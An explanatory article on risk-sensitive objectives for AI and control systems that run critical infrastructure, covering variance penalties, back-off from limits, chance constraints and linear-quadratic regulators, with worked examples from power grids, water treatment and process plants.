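# Risk-sensitive objectives and variance penalties for AI that controls critical infrastructure

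## AI controllers in critical infrastructure and what they are trained to maximise

A risk-sensitive objective scores a controller on the range of results it can produce as well as on its average result. A common example is the variance penalty, which lowers the score more the further results spread around their average. Engineers consider such objectives for power grids, water systems and industrial plants because a controller that performs well on average in these settings can still, on rare occasions, do great damage.

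Critical infrastructure is the set of systems that a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, fuel, transport and communications. Governments define it differently. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency uses a list of 55 national critical functions, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*. Failure in any of these systems can have serious consequences. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, contrast a bank, where a faulty AI model might send someone a needless fraud alert, with an electric or water utility, where a faulty control system might cut off power or water. They also expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would leave people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time.

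### AI that advises and AI that acts

A controller's objective matters more when no person stands between its output and the equipment. *AI Characteristics for Regulatory Consideration* (Dennis, 2023) sets out the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's notional scale of human involvement. Level 0 means no AI. At level 1, AI offers guidance that does not affect plant safety or control. At level 2, an algorithm makes recommendations that could affect safety, and a person vets them and carries them out. At level 3, the algorithm itself decides and operates while people oversee it, and at level 4 it does so without relying on human oversight. A badly chosen objective produces bad advice at levels 1 and 2, which an operator may catch, but from level 3 the equipment has already moved by the time anyone checks.

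Dennis also distinguishes autonomy from automation, which is much older. A reactor protection system acts without human involvement when a measurement passes a set limit, but it follows a rule that engineers wrote in advance. An autonomous system can respond to situations that nobody anticipated or programmed it to handle.

Operators of large power grids have so far used AI to advise people rather than to control the grid. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, lists two current uses of machine learning in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025): forecasting battery charge and large flexible loads, and detecting anomalies in market prices. In October 2026, the chief strategy officer of PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, wrote, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid," and added that the operator's discretion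 mattered more than ever (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). Rerouting power by switching equipment inside substations also remains manual work. According to *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), human operators rely on past practice because no tractable method finds the best configuration at scale. A single substation in the paper's larger test grids can have more than 65,000 configurations.

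AI control has gone further in water treatment. At the Hwaseong plant in South Korea, the state water company K-water uses AI to control all eight treatment processes, from the intake valves to the ozone dose. Shin (2025), in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, describes how chemical dosing has changed. Operators used to run a laboratory test, consult a reference table and set the dose by hand, and could take more than half an hour to respond to a sudden change in the water. Now software reads the temperature, acidity, turbidity (cloudiness) and electrical conductivity of the incoming water, assigns it to one of ten types, predicts the right dose and injects it. Across the plant, the models make new predictions every one to five minutes. The plant has cut its chemical use by 14% and its power use by 10%, according to *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study by the Blue Dot Network,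 an international certification scheme for infrastructure. K-water has since extended the system to 43 plants.

Several AI agents directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where a solvent, amine, strips carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide out of natural gas. Yokogawa (2025), the Japanese automation company that built the agents, trained them in a simulator of the plant and checked their reliability, then introduced them in three phases. It connected them to the existing control system to keep that system's safety functions. In early results, the plant used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and needed far fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

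Neither plant runs without people or conventional safeguards, and both would sit at about level 3 on the nuclear regulator's scale. The Blue Dot Network probably overstates Hwaseong's autonomy when it says the plant does not rely on manual intervention in a crisis, such as a surge of turbid water after heavy rain. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government recorded that people have little part in the calculated doses there, but also that the plant employs 25 staff in teams of four. The technique is spreading elsewhere in South Korea. In April 2026, Busan launched a project to bring autonomous operation to a local waterworks (Busan Metropolitan City, *Mayor Park Heong-joon*, 2026). Regulators have begun to examine how widely AI is used in this way. New York's regulator opened an audit of AI at gas, water and electric utilities on 17 September 2026 (Walton, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk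 in ‘growing dependency’*, 2026).

### The control loop

A controller, whether a person or a program, works in a loop. At each step it observes the *state* of the system, such as the flow on every power line, and takes an *action*, such as opening a switch. The next state depends partly on that action and partly on *disturbances*, which are events the controller does not choose, such as a cloud over a solar farm or a storm that brings down a line. The controller's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes.

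RL2Grid is a set of simulated power grids that Marchesini and colleagues built with transmission operators. One run covers a month in five-minute steps, or roughly 8,600 decisions. The state includes each generator's output, the demand at each point and the status of each line. The controller can switch connections or change how much the generators produce. In some of the grids, a simulated "opponent" disconnects a random line without warning, and the controller cannot reconnect it for several steps.

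After each step the controller receives a number, the *reward*, that scores how things went. (Control engineers more often count a *cost*, where lower is better. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed.) In RL2Grid the reward is a weighted sum:

R = α·R_survive + β·R_overload + η·R_cost

The survival term rewards the controller for every step on which the grid stays up. The overload term shrinks as lines approach their capacity and turns negative when they exceed it. The cost term subtracts the expense of rescheduling generators and of energy lost in transmission. Whoever chooses the weights α, β and η decides how much it is worth spending to avoid an overload.

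The *return* is the total reward over a run. Many algorithms discount future rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99 and five-minute steps, a blackout eight hours away counts for a little over a third as much as one now, and a blackout a day away counts for about 6% as much.

### Average, spread and tail

Because disturbances are random, the same policy can produce a different return on each run. The *expected return* is the average return over all possible runs, weighted by their probability. Two policies can have the same expected return and still behave very differently.

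Suppose two controllers regulate the voltage in a town, and each is penalised for every minute the voltage spends outside its permitted band. Under controller A, the voltage is outside the band for 8 minutes on half of all days and 12 minutes on the other half. Under controller B, it is outside for 5 minutes on 95 days in 100 and 105 minutes on the remaining five. Both average 10 minutes a day.

| Cost per day (lower is better) | Controller A | Controller B |
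|---|---|---|
| Average, minutes | 10 | 10 |
| Variance, minutes squared | 4 | 475 |
| Standard deviation, minutes | 2 | 21.8 |
| 90% quantile, minutes | 12 | 5 |
| 99% quantile, minutes | 12 | 105 |

The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean. Controller A is always 2 minutes from its mean, so its variance is 2² = 4. Controller B's variance is 0.95 × 5² + 0.05 × 95² = 475. Because the distances are squared, the few very bad days contribute about 451 of the 475. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, so it is measured in minutes.

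A *quantile* marks a position in the distribution. The 90% quantile of the cost is the smallest value that the cost stays at or below with a probability of at least 90%. The average alone gives no reason to prefer either controller, but controller B has a lower 90% quantile than controller A because its bad days are too rare to affect it. Those days do affect the 99% quantile, which is lower for controller A. The *tail* is the rare, worst part of the distribution, here the five days in a hundred on which the town has nearly two hours of bad voltage.

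### What reinforcement learning maximises

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy so that actions which led to high returns become more likely. Since trials include failures, designers of infrastructure controllers usually run them in a simulator, as Yokogawa did for Fadhili. Some algorithms, such as Q-learning, estimate the expected return that would follow each available action and pick the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly, in whatever direction raises the average return over a batch of sampled runs. The standard algorithms of both kinds are *risk-neutral*, meaning that they rank policies only by expected return. If controller B's ordinary days improved from 5 minutes to 4, its average over all days would fall to about 9 minutes, and a risk-neutral algorithm would choose it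 over controller A despite B's bad days.

Designers can add explicit safety limits, but these tend to apply to averages too. Marchesini and colleagues define versions of their tasks that constrain unsafe events, such as overloaded lines or parts of the grid cut off from the rest. They observe that limits which must hold at every moment describe power systems better, but existing algorithms can more easily handle limits on the total accumulated over a run. The usual method then keeps the *expected* total below a threshold, which a policy can do with many harmless violations or a few severe ones.

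K-water's controllers at Hwaseong use supervised models rather than ones that learn by trial and error. Engineers fit them to between one and three years of plant data to predict quantities such as the right coagulant dose, so there is no return to maximise. Engineers usually fit such models by minimising the average error over past data, but a model can have a low average error and still make large errors in the few hours of a rare storm. Yokogawa did not state in its announcement what reward the Fadhili agents maximise, so it is unclear whether their training accounted for spread.

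### Randomness and ignorance

The figures for controllers A and B assume that the designer knows the probabilities. In practice, the designer faces two kinds of uncertainty. The first is randomness in the system itself, called aleatoric uncertainty. Even with a perfect statistical description of storms, nobody can say which line the next one will bring down. The second is the designer's ignorance of the system, called epistemic uncertainty. For example, the simulator may have the wrong storm frequency or leave out a way in which the equipment can fail.

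Suppose that the 5% chance of a bad day under controller B came from a simulator, and that the true figure is 10%. The average loss is then 15 minutes, not 10, and controller B is the worse choice. Running the simulator for another million days would not reveal the mistake, because it would only estimate the wrong number more precisely. Sampling from a model can measure randomness, but reducing ignorance about the model itself takes outside evidence, such as field data, tests on real equipment or engineers' experience of past floods.

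Hwaseong's dosing software works from four readings of the raw water and a few years of records. A pollutant that altered none of those readings would not change the calculated dose, however dangerous it was. Yokogawa defines autonomous control AI as robust enough to handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent". Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) are more doubtful. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, they argue that AI designed for uncertainty that statistics can represent will struggle with cascading failures and crises that exceed its training assumptions, so they would keep its autonomy bounded. They make a governance argument rather than report an experiment, but their underlying point is hard to dispute, because a probability calculation covers only the events that someone has put into it.

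Every risk-sensitive objective addresses randomness by changing how much weight the controller gives to bad outcomes already in its model. Only some also help protect against ignorance of how the real system behaves, for instance by preparing for the least favourable of several plausible models. A variance estimated from the same simulated runs as the average does not reflect types of failure that never occur in those runs.

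## Why engineers penalise variance instead of maximising the average

A variance penalty subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return. For a policy π with return G, the resulting *mean-variance objective* is

J(π) = E[G] − λ·Var(G)

The *risk weight* λ is the amount of average return that the designer would give up to lower the variance by one unit. At λ = 0 the objective is risk-neutral. Voltage controllers A and B have the same average, but with λ = 0.01 the average plus the variance penalty is 10.04 minutes a day for A and 14.75 for B, so even a small weight rules out B.

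The variance penalty comes from finance. In *Portfolio Selection* (1952), Markowitz rejected the rule that investors should simply maximise expected return, because it never favours diversification, which he considered both common and sensible. An investor following the rule would put everything into the security with the highest expected return, since a mixture's expected return is only a weighted average of the expected returns of its parts. Penalising variance gives the investor a reason to diversify, because a mixture's variance depends on how its parts move together. Holding shares in sixty railways protects an investor less than spreading the same sum across railways, utilities and mines, which are less likely to do badly at the same time.

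Markowitz proposed computing every *efficient* portfolio, meaning one with the lowest variance available at its level of expected return, and letting the investor choose among them. He did not propose a single value of λ, which would select one of these portfolios in advance.

Engineers have their own reasons for penalising variance. Damage often grows faster than the deviation that causes it, a plant can run closer to a limit when the quantity being limited varies less, and variance is easy to measure.

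### Damage grows faster than deviation

Resistance heats a power line in proportion to the square of the current. A steady 100 amperes therefore produces heat in proportion to 100², or 10,000. If the current instead averages 100 amperes with a standard deviation of 30, the average heat is proportional to

E[I²] = m² + σ² = 100² + 30² = 10,900

which is 9% more. An hour at 130 amperes adds 6,900 units to the heat of an ordinary hour, while an hour at 70 amperes saves only 5,100, so the two do not cancel. An engineer who scored a controller by its average current would miss the extra heat. Adding σ² puts it back exactly, whatever the shape of the distribution, because the average of a square depends only on the mean and the variance.

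*Variance-Aware Optimal Power Flow* (Bienstock and Shukla, 2017) gives each generator a cost that includes a term in the square of its output. A generator that varies its output to compensate for changes in the wind therefore costs more on average than one that runs steadily at the same mean output. The extra cost is the quadratic coefficient times the variance of its output.

Most damage is not exactly quadratic. The general argument uses a *utility function* u, which converts an outcome X, such as the return, into its value to whoever bears it. (Whether that should be the operator or the public is a separate dispute.) If each further unit of loss hurts more than the last, u is *concave*: its graph bends downwards, and its second derivative u″ is negative. Near the mean m, a Taylor expansion approximates u by a parabola:

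u(X) ≈ u(m) + u′(m)(X − m) + ½u″(m)(X − m)²

The average of X − m is zero, and the average of (X − m)² is the variance σ². Taking expectations therefore removes the middle term and leaves

E[u(X)] ≈ u(m) + ½u″(m)σ²

Because u″ is negative, the last term is a penalty on variance. Dividing it by u′(m) converts it from utility into the units of the outcome. A gamble with mean m and variance σ² is then worth about as much as a certain outcome of

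m − λσ², where λ = −u″(m) / 2u′(m)

On this account λ is not a matter of taste. It follows from how sharply u bends at the mean.

The approximation can be very good or very poor. Suppose u is the natural logarithm and the outcome has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30. Then λ is 1/200, the penalty is 900/200 = 4.5, and the approximate value of the gamble is 95.5. If the outcome is 70 or 130 with equal probability, the exact value is 95.4. If it is 110 nine times in ten and 10 otherwise, the mean and standard deviation are the same, but the exact value is 86.5, so the variance penalty is only a third of the correct reduction of 13.5.

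Investors also commonly consider variance as well as the average. *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility* (Johnstone and Lindley, 2013) observes that investment decisions are commonly based on mean and variance alone, although most of economics and statistics models rational choice as maximising expected utility. Critics often object that this practice assumes normally distributed returns or a quadratic utility function. In *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility*, Markowitz (2014) replied that either condition would justify the practice, but neither is necessary. He argued that it is justified if a careful choice among mean–variance efficient portfolios comes close to maximising expected utility for many different concave utility functions.

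The approximation is often close. Whelan (2026) used a second-order expansion like the one above to choose portfolios, and it captured at least 95% of the attainable gain in utility. Jondeau and Rockinger (2006), in *Optimal Portfolio Allocation under Higher Moments*, found the approximation good when returns depart moderately from a normal distribution, but warned that it may fail when the departure is large. A grid that runs normally for years and then collapses is more like the gamble between 110 and 10 than the one between 70 and 130. Growing damage is therefore a sound reason to penalise variance when the main concern is ordinary fluctuations, but a much weaker one when it is a rare disaster.

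### Variance sets the distance from a limit

Many plants make the most money, or deliver the most power, when some quantity runs close to a limit. Suppose that the limit is 100 and that the operator will accept a breach at most 1% of the time. Engineers call such a requirement a *chance constraint*:

P(X > 100) ≤ 0.01

The controller holds the average of X at an operating point m, and disturbances spread X around it with standard deviation σ. If X follows a normal distribution, 1% of its values lie more than 2.326 standard deviations above the mean. The operating point must therefore satisfy

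m ≤ 100 − 2.326σ

With σ = 4 the highest permissible operating point is 90.7, and with σ = 2 it is 95.3. The distance between the operating point and the limit is the *back-off*. A controller that halves the standard deviation halves the back-off, so the plant can run almost five units closer to its limit without breaching it more often.

This argument is about the variance of a physical quantity, such as a flow or a temperature, not the variance of the return. A controller can lower one without lowering the other, so the argument supports penalising the variance of the return only to the extent that the two rise and fall together.

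By the 1970s, process engineers had built a business case around back-off, the margin kept between a set point and a quality limit. *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications* (Åström, 1975) explains that, under general trade rules, a customer accepts a batch if no more than a given fraction of it breaches the quality limits. Manufacturers therefore aim somewhat inside the limits. If they reduce the variation, they can move their set points closer to the limits with the same chance of acceptance, and so increase production or save energy and raw material.

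To reduce the variation, Åström used *minimum-variance control*. Let y be the deviation of a quality variable, such as the moisture in paper, from its set point. Let u be the controller's adjustment, such as a change in steam pressure, and let e be a series of independent random shocks. A simple model of the machine is

y(t+1) = −a·y(t) + b·u(t) + c·e(t) + e(t+1)

When the controller chooses u(t), it has or can work out everything on the right-hand side except the new shock e(t+1). It therefore picks the u(t) that makes the other terms cancel. The next deviation is then e(t+1) alone, and no controller can do better, because nothing in the past helps to predict that shock. Once this rule is running, y(t) equals e(t), and the rule simplifies to

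u(t) = ((a − c)/b)·y(t)

Suppose a = −0.9 and c = 0, so nine-tenths of each deviation carries over to the next step. Without control, the deviations accumulate until their standard deviation is 2.3 times that of a single shock. Minimum-variance control reduces the ratio to 1, which cuts the back-off by more than half. The rule does not penalise how hard the controller works the valves, so linear-quadratic control adds a penalty for control action.

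*Computer Control of a Paper Machine* (Åström, 1967) reported early measurements and on-line experience with minimum-variance control. By the mid-1970s engineers had also applied it to the climate inside buildings, supertanker autopilots and a pilot distillation plant. Åström reported that the models had predicted the running controller's performance very accurately in all of these applications. On paper machines, improving moisture or weight by even fractions of a percent could bring substantial savings, according to *Papermaking* (Åström, 1987).

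Muske and Finegan, in *Analysis of a Class of Statistical Techniques for Estimating the Economic Benefit*, measured the effect on a real ethanol distillation column. The product had to be at least 74% ethanol by weight, and making it purer meant recovering less of it. They compared a period when an operator adjusted the column by hand with one when a better control system adjusted it.

| | Manual adjustment | Improved control |
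|---|---|---|
| Average purity, % | 79.82 | 74.54 |
| Standard deviation | 2.495 | 0.263 |
| Share of readings below 74% | 4.2% | 4.3% |

The standard rule for such projects reduces the distance between the average and the limit in proportion to the standard deviation. It predicted a new average of 74.62%, close to the 74.54% the column achieved. Some of that accuracy was luck, because the manual data had two peaks and were far from normal. Muske and Finegan did not expect the rule to do as well in general. The experiment was also short. Readings were taken every two minutes, for 240 minutes and then for 90, so the two violation rates rest on about five violating readings in the first period and two in the second. The more than ninefold fall in the standard deviation is much firmer evidence. The operators used almost all of the benefit to increase production, and the product failed its specification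 about as often as before.

All these figures depend on the assumed distribution. Cantelli's inequality gives a limit that holds for any distribution with a known mean and variance. For any t > 0,

P(X − m ≥ t) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to the permitted probability ε and solving for t gives a back-off of σ√((1 − ε)/ε). At ε = 0.01 the back-off is 9.95 standard deviations, which lowers the permissible operating points to 60.2 and 80.1. The margin is this large because it has to cover distributions such as one with σ = 4 and an average of 60.2, where the quantity sits at 59.8 for 99% of the time and jumps to 100 for the remaining 1%.

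Engineers usually know something about the shape. Roald, Oldewurtel and colleagues (2015), in *Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints*, collected the factors that apply under different assumptions. At a 1% violation probability and a limit of 100, they give these operating points:

| What the engineer assumes | Back-off in standard deviations | Operating point, σ = 4 | Operating point, σ = 2 |
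|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 2.33 | 90.7 | 95.3 |
| One peak, symmetric | 4.71 | 81.1 | 90.6 |
| One peak | 6.59 | 73.6 | 86.8 |
| Mean and variance only (Cantelli) | 9.95 | 60.2 | 80.1 |

Halving the standard deviation halves the back-off in every row, so the case for reducing variance does not depend on the distribution being normal. The gain is largest when the engineer knows least about the distribution's shape. It is about 20 units under Cantelli's inequality, compared with fewer than five under a normal distribution.

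Roald and colleagues tried these margins on *optimal power flow*, the calculation operators use to choose the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand without overloading any line. They took a standard test grid with 118 connection points, added real forecast errors from the Austrian grid, and allowed a 10% chance of breaking each limit. A plan that ignored the errors broke some limits in 80% of cases. A plan with margins based on a normal distribution broke no limit in more than 11% of cases. A plan with margins based only on the mean and covariance broke the active limits in 0.25% of cases on average, but it cost the most.

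The margins that assumed a normal distribution worked even though statistical tests rejected normality for most of the limits. Each line flow is a weighted sum of many separate forecast errors, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution, at least near the middle, which is the region the margin depends on at a 10% violation probability. The result gives little assurance about a limit that may be violated only once in 10,000 hours. Roald and colleagues recommend the normal assumption where the violation probability is a guideline, and a more cautious one where it is a strict limit. They also calculated the mean and covariance from the same data they used to test the plans, which makes all the margins look more reliable than they would be in use.

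In a grid, the operator can choose where the variance goes. When the wind drops, other generators make up the difference, and the share that each contributes determines which lines carry the fluctuations. Bienstock and Shukla start from a constraint of the same form as before, with a safety factor ν in place of 2.326:

|average flow| + ν × (standard deviation of flow) ≤ line limit

A plan can satisfy this constraint on every line and still leave the flows on some lines highly variable. These swings can disturb voltages and transformers and make the system harder for operators to understand. *Variance-aware optimal power flow* therefore adds a penalty on the variance of line flows to the cost of generation. On a test grid with 2,746 connection points and ν = 3, two rounds of adjustment cut the total variance on the most important lines by 29%, from about 63,000 to 45,000, although the paper's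 summary gives the reduction as roughly 40%. The expected cost of generation hardly changed.

Penalising variance on the wrong lines can increase the total variance. In a small network that Bienstock and Shukla designed to show the problem, one line carries all of the fluctuation. An operator can halve the variance on that line by giving 29% of the balancing work to a generator at the end of a long chain of lines. But this spreads fluctuation to every line in the chain and raises the total variance by 44%. Relative to each line's capacity, the result is about 20 times worse than before.

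The back-off argument is also used in reinforcement learning. *Risk-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Control of Stochastic Linear Systems* (Esmaeili, Niknejad and Modares, 2025) combines a learned controller with a second one, designed from data to keep the variance of safety violations low. The second controller's margins are set with Cantelli's factor, and the permitted risk is divided among the limits. These margins widen quickly as the number of limits grows. If ten limits share a total risk of 1% equally, each may be violated with a probability of at most 0.1%, and Cantelli's factor rises from 9.95 to 31.6. The equivalent factor for a normal distribution rises only from 2.33 to 3.09.

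Back-off penalises the standard deviation rather than the variance. If each unit of operating level is worth v, then lowering σ by one unit gains 2.326v under a normal distribution, whatever the starting value of σ. The penalty λσ² falls by 7λ when σ drops from 4 to 3, but only 3λ when it drops from 2 to 1. A single λ can therefore match the real gain only near one value of σ. Where a definite limit exists, engineers can avoid this mismatch by using the chance constraint directly.

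### Variance is easy to estimate and to tune

A designer who penalises variance has to estimate one extra quantity, the variance, and set one extra number, the weight of the penalty. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, compare this approach with methods that model the whole distribution of returns and with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst stated fraction of outcomes. They argue that practitioners in manufacturing and process control still prefer the mean-variance objective because it relates directly to process variability, a concept those practitioners already use.

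Existing records often contain the data these methods need. Muske and Finegan's method starts from ordinary operating data, and Roald and colleagues' margins require only the means and covariances of past forecast errors. In their formulation, the margins do not depend on the generator outputs, so a computer can calculate them in advance. The remaining problem is no harder to solve than one that ignores uncertainty.

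Variance also takes less data to estimate than the frequency of a rare event. With 1,000 independent readings from a normal distribution, the typical error in the estimated standard deviation is about 2%. If a breach occurs on average once in 1,000 readings, the same amount of data would contain no breaches more than a third of the time. To estimate the breach frequency to within about 10%, an engineer would need to see around 100 breaches, which would take about 100,000 readings.

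This advantage disappears when rare events cause most of the variance, as they do for controller B. A month of B's data has a 21% chance of containing no bad days. An engineer who had only such a month to go on would measure zero variance and conclude that B was steadier than A.

The variance of the return is also harder to estimate than the variance of a temperature. A learning algorithm can estimate the expected return step by step from each reward and the expected return of the next state. No rule this simple exists for the variance, so most existing methods train a second model to estimate it. Panda and colleagues point out that this doubles the number of learned models and that errors in the second model can mislead the controller.

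Their own method replaces the second model with a measure of how much the algorithm's value estimates vary. In a case study of superconductor manufacturing, it cut the variability of the product's critical current by 74%. Their proof that the algorithm converges requires only that the variance estimate be bounded, so it does not guarantee that the controller penalises the true variance of its return.

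λ is also harder to interpret than it first appears. In the voltage example, λ = 0.01 means that the designer would accept one more minute out of band on an average day to remove 100 squared minutes of variance. Few operators have a view on how much a squared minute should matter. The number also depends on the units, since the same preference requires λ = 0.6 if the cost is in hours. Simplicity explains much of the penalty's popularity, but it does not show that variance is the right thing to reduce.

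### If failures were priced correctly

If the reward already includes all the harm a blackout does to everyone affected, the expected return weights that harm by its probability. On the usual theory of rational choice, this leaves nothing out, so a variance penalty would count the same harm twice.

A blackout that costs $1 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year has an expected loss of $1 million a year. Judged by expected loss alone, a measure that removed the risk for $3 million a year would not be worth buying. But with losses measured in millions of dollars, the variance is 999, so a penalty of λ times the variance, with λ = 0.01, adds about $10 million a year to the cost of doing nothing. The controller would buy the protection, spending three times as much as it saved on average.

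The objection also changes what the line-heating example shows. If the objective already measures heat, its average includes the extra 9%, and adding σ² again would count 18%. Damage that grows in this way is therefore a reason to include the damage in the reward at its true rate. A variance penalty is a substitute for doing so when designers have scored something else, such as the current.

Engineers can also choose a back-off without a variance penalty. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty*, simulated the continuous production of an antibody drug. The most profitable level of one sugar structure on the antibody was 35%, exactly the regulatory minimum, and the manufacturer had to reject anything below it. Their loss combined the cost of violations with the cost of operating away from 35%. An ordinary feedback controller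 had an average loss of 1.43. Adding a filter that changed the controller's action whenever it predicted a violation reduced the loss to 1.06. Adding a fixed safety margin to the filter prevented every violation but raised the loss to 1.28, so preventing the remaining violations cost more than it saved. Wang and colleagues then let the system adjust the margin as it ran to minimise the average loss, with no term for variance. Violation costs fell by more than 60% compared with having no such method.

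Irreversible losses are a good reason to use some risk-sensitive objective, but a poor reason to choose a variance penalty. An average makes sense when good and bad runs can offset each other, but a thousand quiet days do not make up for a reservoir that stays poisoned for years. Maximising the average can account for this harm if the objective counts every year without water and does not discount later years too heavily. Someone may still want extra protection against an outcome that nobody can undo, and a concave utility function can represent that preference. But irreversible losses tend to be large and rare, and the quadratic approximation behind the variance penalty is least accurate for such losses.

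A better argument for penalising variance is that engineers often can't price the harm they want to avoid, so they can't include it in an average. Drug manufacturers know what a rejected batch costs, but there is no agreed cost for a regional blackout. Even in factories, Åström noted, steadier quality is often very difficult to value in money. Bienstock and Shukla's line-flow penalty covers other harms that are hard to price, such as confusion in the control room, which their generation costs leave out. A chance constraint requires only a tolerable frequency of breaches, which an operator may be able to name without knowing what a breach would cost.

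However, every such choice implies a cost for a breach. Suppose each unit of operating level is worth v and a breach costs C. With σ = 4 and normal noise, raising the operating level slightly from 90.7 increases the probability of a breach by about 0.0067 per unit. Stopping at 90.7 makes sense if 0.0067C equals v, so that a breach costs about 150 times as much as one unit of operating level is worth. If better control then halves σ while v and C stay the same, the best operating point is 94.8, with a violation probability of about 0.5%. Keeping to the 1% rule moves the plant to 95.3 instead, as if a breach had become half as costly. An operator using the correct cost would use part of the improvement to make a breach less likely, while the usual practice in process control is to use all of it to raise output. The reply therefore holds, but operators who rely on a variance penalty or a chance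 constraint should still work out the breach cost it implies.

The remaining reply concerns simulators. If no blackout ever occurs in training, its price has no effect, however high the designer sets it. That is true, but the variance of the return misses the same blackouts. A penalty can help only if ordinary fluctuations carry some information about the missing event. For a physical quantity near a limit, they often do. Suppose that an event missing from the simulator raises the quantity in the earlier example by 5 units:

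| Standard deviation | Operating point | Chance of breach normally | Chance of breach during the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.7 | 1% | 14% |
| 2 | 90.7 | below 0.001% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 95.3 | 1% | 57% |

Halving the standard deviation makes a breach during the event about nine times less likely if the operator doesn't change the operating point. If the operator moves it closer to the limit, as process engineers normally do when control improves, a breach becomes four times more likely than before. This reply therefore holds for penalties on physical quantities near a limit, and only if the operator keeps the extra margin from steadier control.

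## Variance penalties in linear feedback control

The *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR) penalizes adjustments as well as deviations, unlike Åström's minimum-variance control. Engineers can calculate the best LQR controller exactly, with or without a variance penalty, so they can easily see what the penalty changes.

### The linear-quadratic regulator

The LQR describes a system with a linear equation:

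x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t+1)

The state x lists the deviations from their set points, such as the frequency error at each generator, and u lists the controller's adjustments. The matrix A describes how deviations carry over to the next step, and B describes how the system responds to adjustments. The random shocks w are independent from one step to the next. Each step has a cost, where lower is better:

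x(t)ᵀQx(t) + u(t)ᵀRu(t)

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) minimises the expected total cost over a run. With a single deviation x and a single adjustment u, the cost at each step is Qx² + Ru². The designer chooses Q and R to reflect how undesirable deviations and adjustments are, respectively.

Engineers find the best controller by working backwards from the last step. Take the simplest case, with A = B = R = 1 and shocks that average zero. Suppose that the expected cost from the next step onwards is V times the square of the next deviation, plus a constant. The controller should then choose the u that minimises u² + V(x + u)², which is

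u = −V/(V + 1) · x

Substituting this action back into the cost gives the value of V one step earlier:

V(earlier) = Q + V − V²/(V + 1)

This is the simplest form of the *Riccati equation*. With Q = 1, V equals 1 at the last step, then 1.5, 1.6 and 1.615 at the steps before it, and settles at 1.618. The *feedback gain*, V/(V + 1), settles at 0.618, so the controller corrects about 62% of the deviation at each step. In a large system, V and the gain are matrices, but the calculation works the same way.

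The shape of the noise plays no part in it. Write the next state as x̂ + δ, where x̂ is the value the controller can predict and δ is the part of the shock that it cannot. If δ has variance σ², then

E[V(x̂ + δ)²] = Vx̂² + Vσ²

The controller can change x̂ but not Vσ², so its best action depends only on the average shock. Engineers call this property *certainty equivalence*. Two sites with the same average wind would get the same controller, even if one had steady wind and the other had rare, violent gusts.

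An LQR penalises the variance of a physical quantity x, because the average of x² includes the variance of x. It is still risk-neutral, because it ignores the variance of the *cost*.

### Sain's minimal-cost-variance control

Sain (1965) argued in *On Minimal-Variance Control of Linear Systems with Quadratic Loss* that an average is a sensible criterion for a system that repeats the same task many times, as in target practice. When there is only one attempt, average behaviour may be unsatisfactory, especially if the standard deviation is large. A grid operator in a once-in-decades storm effectively has only one attempt.

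Sain (1966), in *Control of linear systems according to the minimal variance criterion*, minimised the variance of the total cost while holding its expected value at a chosen level. Engineers now call this *minimal-cost-variance control*. Varying the chosen level gives a set of trade-offs between average cost and variance, much like Markowitz's efficient portfolios.

Two results in Sain's thesis recur in later work. First, the best control depended in general on both the variance of the noise and its third moment, which measures how lopsided the noise is. The dependence on the third moment disappeared in the worked examples, where the noise was normally distributed. Second, in one of these examples, the variance of the cost changed relatively little as the permitted average cost rose, because most of that variance came directly from the noise. The thesis considered controllers that plan all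 their actions in advance, which limits how much they can do about a shock.

Others have since used the idea with feedback. *Variance Reduction of Quadcopter Trajectory Tracking in Turbulent Wind* (2021), for example, describes a controller for a small drone that minimises a weighted sum of the mean and variance of the cost.

### Limiting the surprise in each step's cost

Tsiamis, Kalogerias and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Constrained Linear-Quadratic Regulators*, minimised the usual LQR cost while limiting a different variance. Just before each step, the controller can calculate the expected cost of the next state, but the shock will make the actual cost differ. The *predictive variance* is the average squared difference between the two. They required the sum of the predictive variances over a run to be at most ε.

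A variance of a squared quantity involves fourth powers, which would normally make the problem much harder than an LQR. It doesn't here, as the case of a single deviation shows. The cost of the next state is

Q(x̂ + δ)² = Qx̂² + 2Qx̂δ + Qδ²

The controller can predict an average of Qx̂² + Qσ². Subtracting this from the actual cost leaves the surprise:

2Qx̂δ + Q(δ² − σ²)

Squaring the surprise and averaging over the possible shocks gives the predictive variance:

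4Q²σ²x̂² + 4Q²m₃x̂ + Q²Var(δ²)

Here m₃ is the third moment, the average of δ³. Fourth powers appear only in the last term, which depends only on the noise. The controller can influence only x̂, which appears to at most the second power. The constraint is therefore quadratic, like the LQR cost, so the same backwards calculation solves the problem.

The first term is large when the predicted state is far from its set point, because the same shock then changes the cost more. Moving from 0 to 1 raises the square by 1, while moving from 9 to 10 raises it by 19. When the designer adds λ times the predictive variance to the cost, this term raises the penalty on deviations. With several state variables, and with W as the covariance matrix of the noise, the penalty rises from

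Q to Q + 4λQWQ

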